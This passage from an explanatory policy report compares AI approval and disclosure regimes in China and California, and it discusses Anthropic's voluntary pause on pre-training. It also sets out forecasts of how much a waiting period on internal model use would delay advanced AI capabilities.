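
Nobody seems to have measured whether approval or disclosure reduces severe harm from AI. A direct comparison would be difficult, since catastrophes are rare and China and California differ in far more than their AI laws. The CAC also does not publish its refusals, and California's first annual count of safety incidents is not due until January 2027.

The evidence that approval makes companies test more comes mainly from mathematical models and the history of medicines. For example, Carpenter and Ezell cite data on studies that companies had promised to do after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31%) and submitted another eight studies for review. This fits the idea that a regulator has the most influence before it approves a drug, although studies after approval can also be slow for ordinary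 scientific reasons.

The figure of nine public risk assessments among 857 model releases shows how little developers disclose when most of them have no duty to do so, but it doesn't measure the effect of a duty. The leading American companies were already publishing long system cards before SB 53, so their documents are a poor test of the law. A better test would compare what the less forthcoming large developers published before and after January 2026, though longer disclosures would not necessarily mean safer models.

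Forecasters have tried to estimate how much time a delay might gain, using a model of AI progress. No law yet requires the delays they studied.

### Anthropic's delay to training

Delays to training itself have so far been voluntary. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said the delay of at least six weeks from November was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

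The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure for the effect on AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can still find better methods to use when training starts.

The delay could still be useful despite that estimate. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, and it would have six weeks to work on them even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. To judge the benefit, outsiders would need to know what improved in that time, which the forecast doesn't show.

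Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. In the example, a 90-day wait would prevent this use from day 121 until the model's launch on day 211, but the company could still use the model for other internal work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

| Waiting period | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
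|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The delay can be longer than the waiting period because the wait applies to each new generation of models. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

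The two sets of estimates are less independent than they look, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. If companies could avoid the rule by calling a new model a minor update, it would gain less time.

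Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland wants a longer slowdown and thinks it would probably require an agreement with China, because America's lead is too short for the country to slow down alone for many years. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he too supports coordination with China, and he welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries.

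Congress may take up some of these ideas after Democrats gain control of both chambers in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled and that the White House could still resist new bills. Meanwhile, Anthropic can resume pre-training when it considers its own security and alignment good enough, without seeking government approval.
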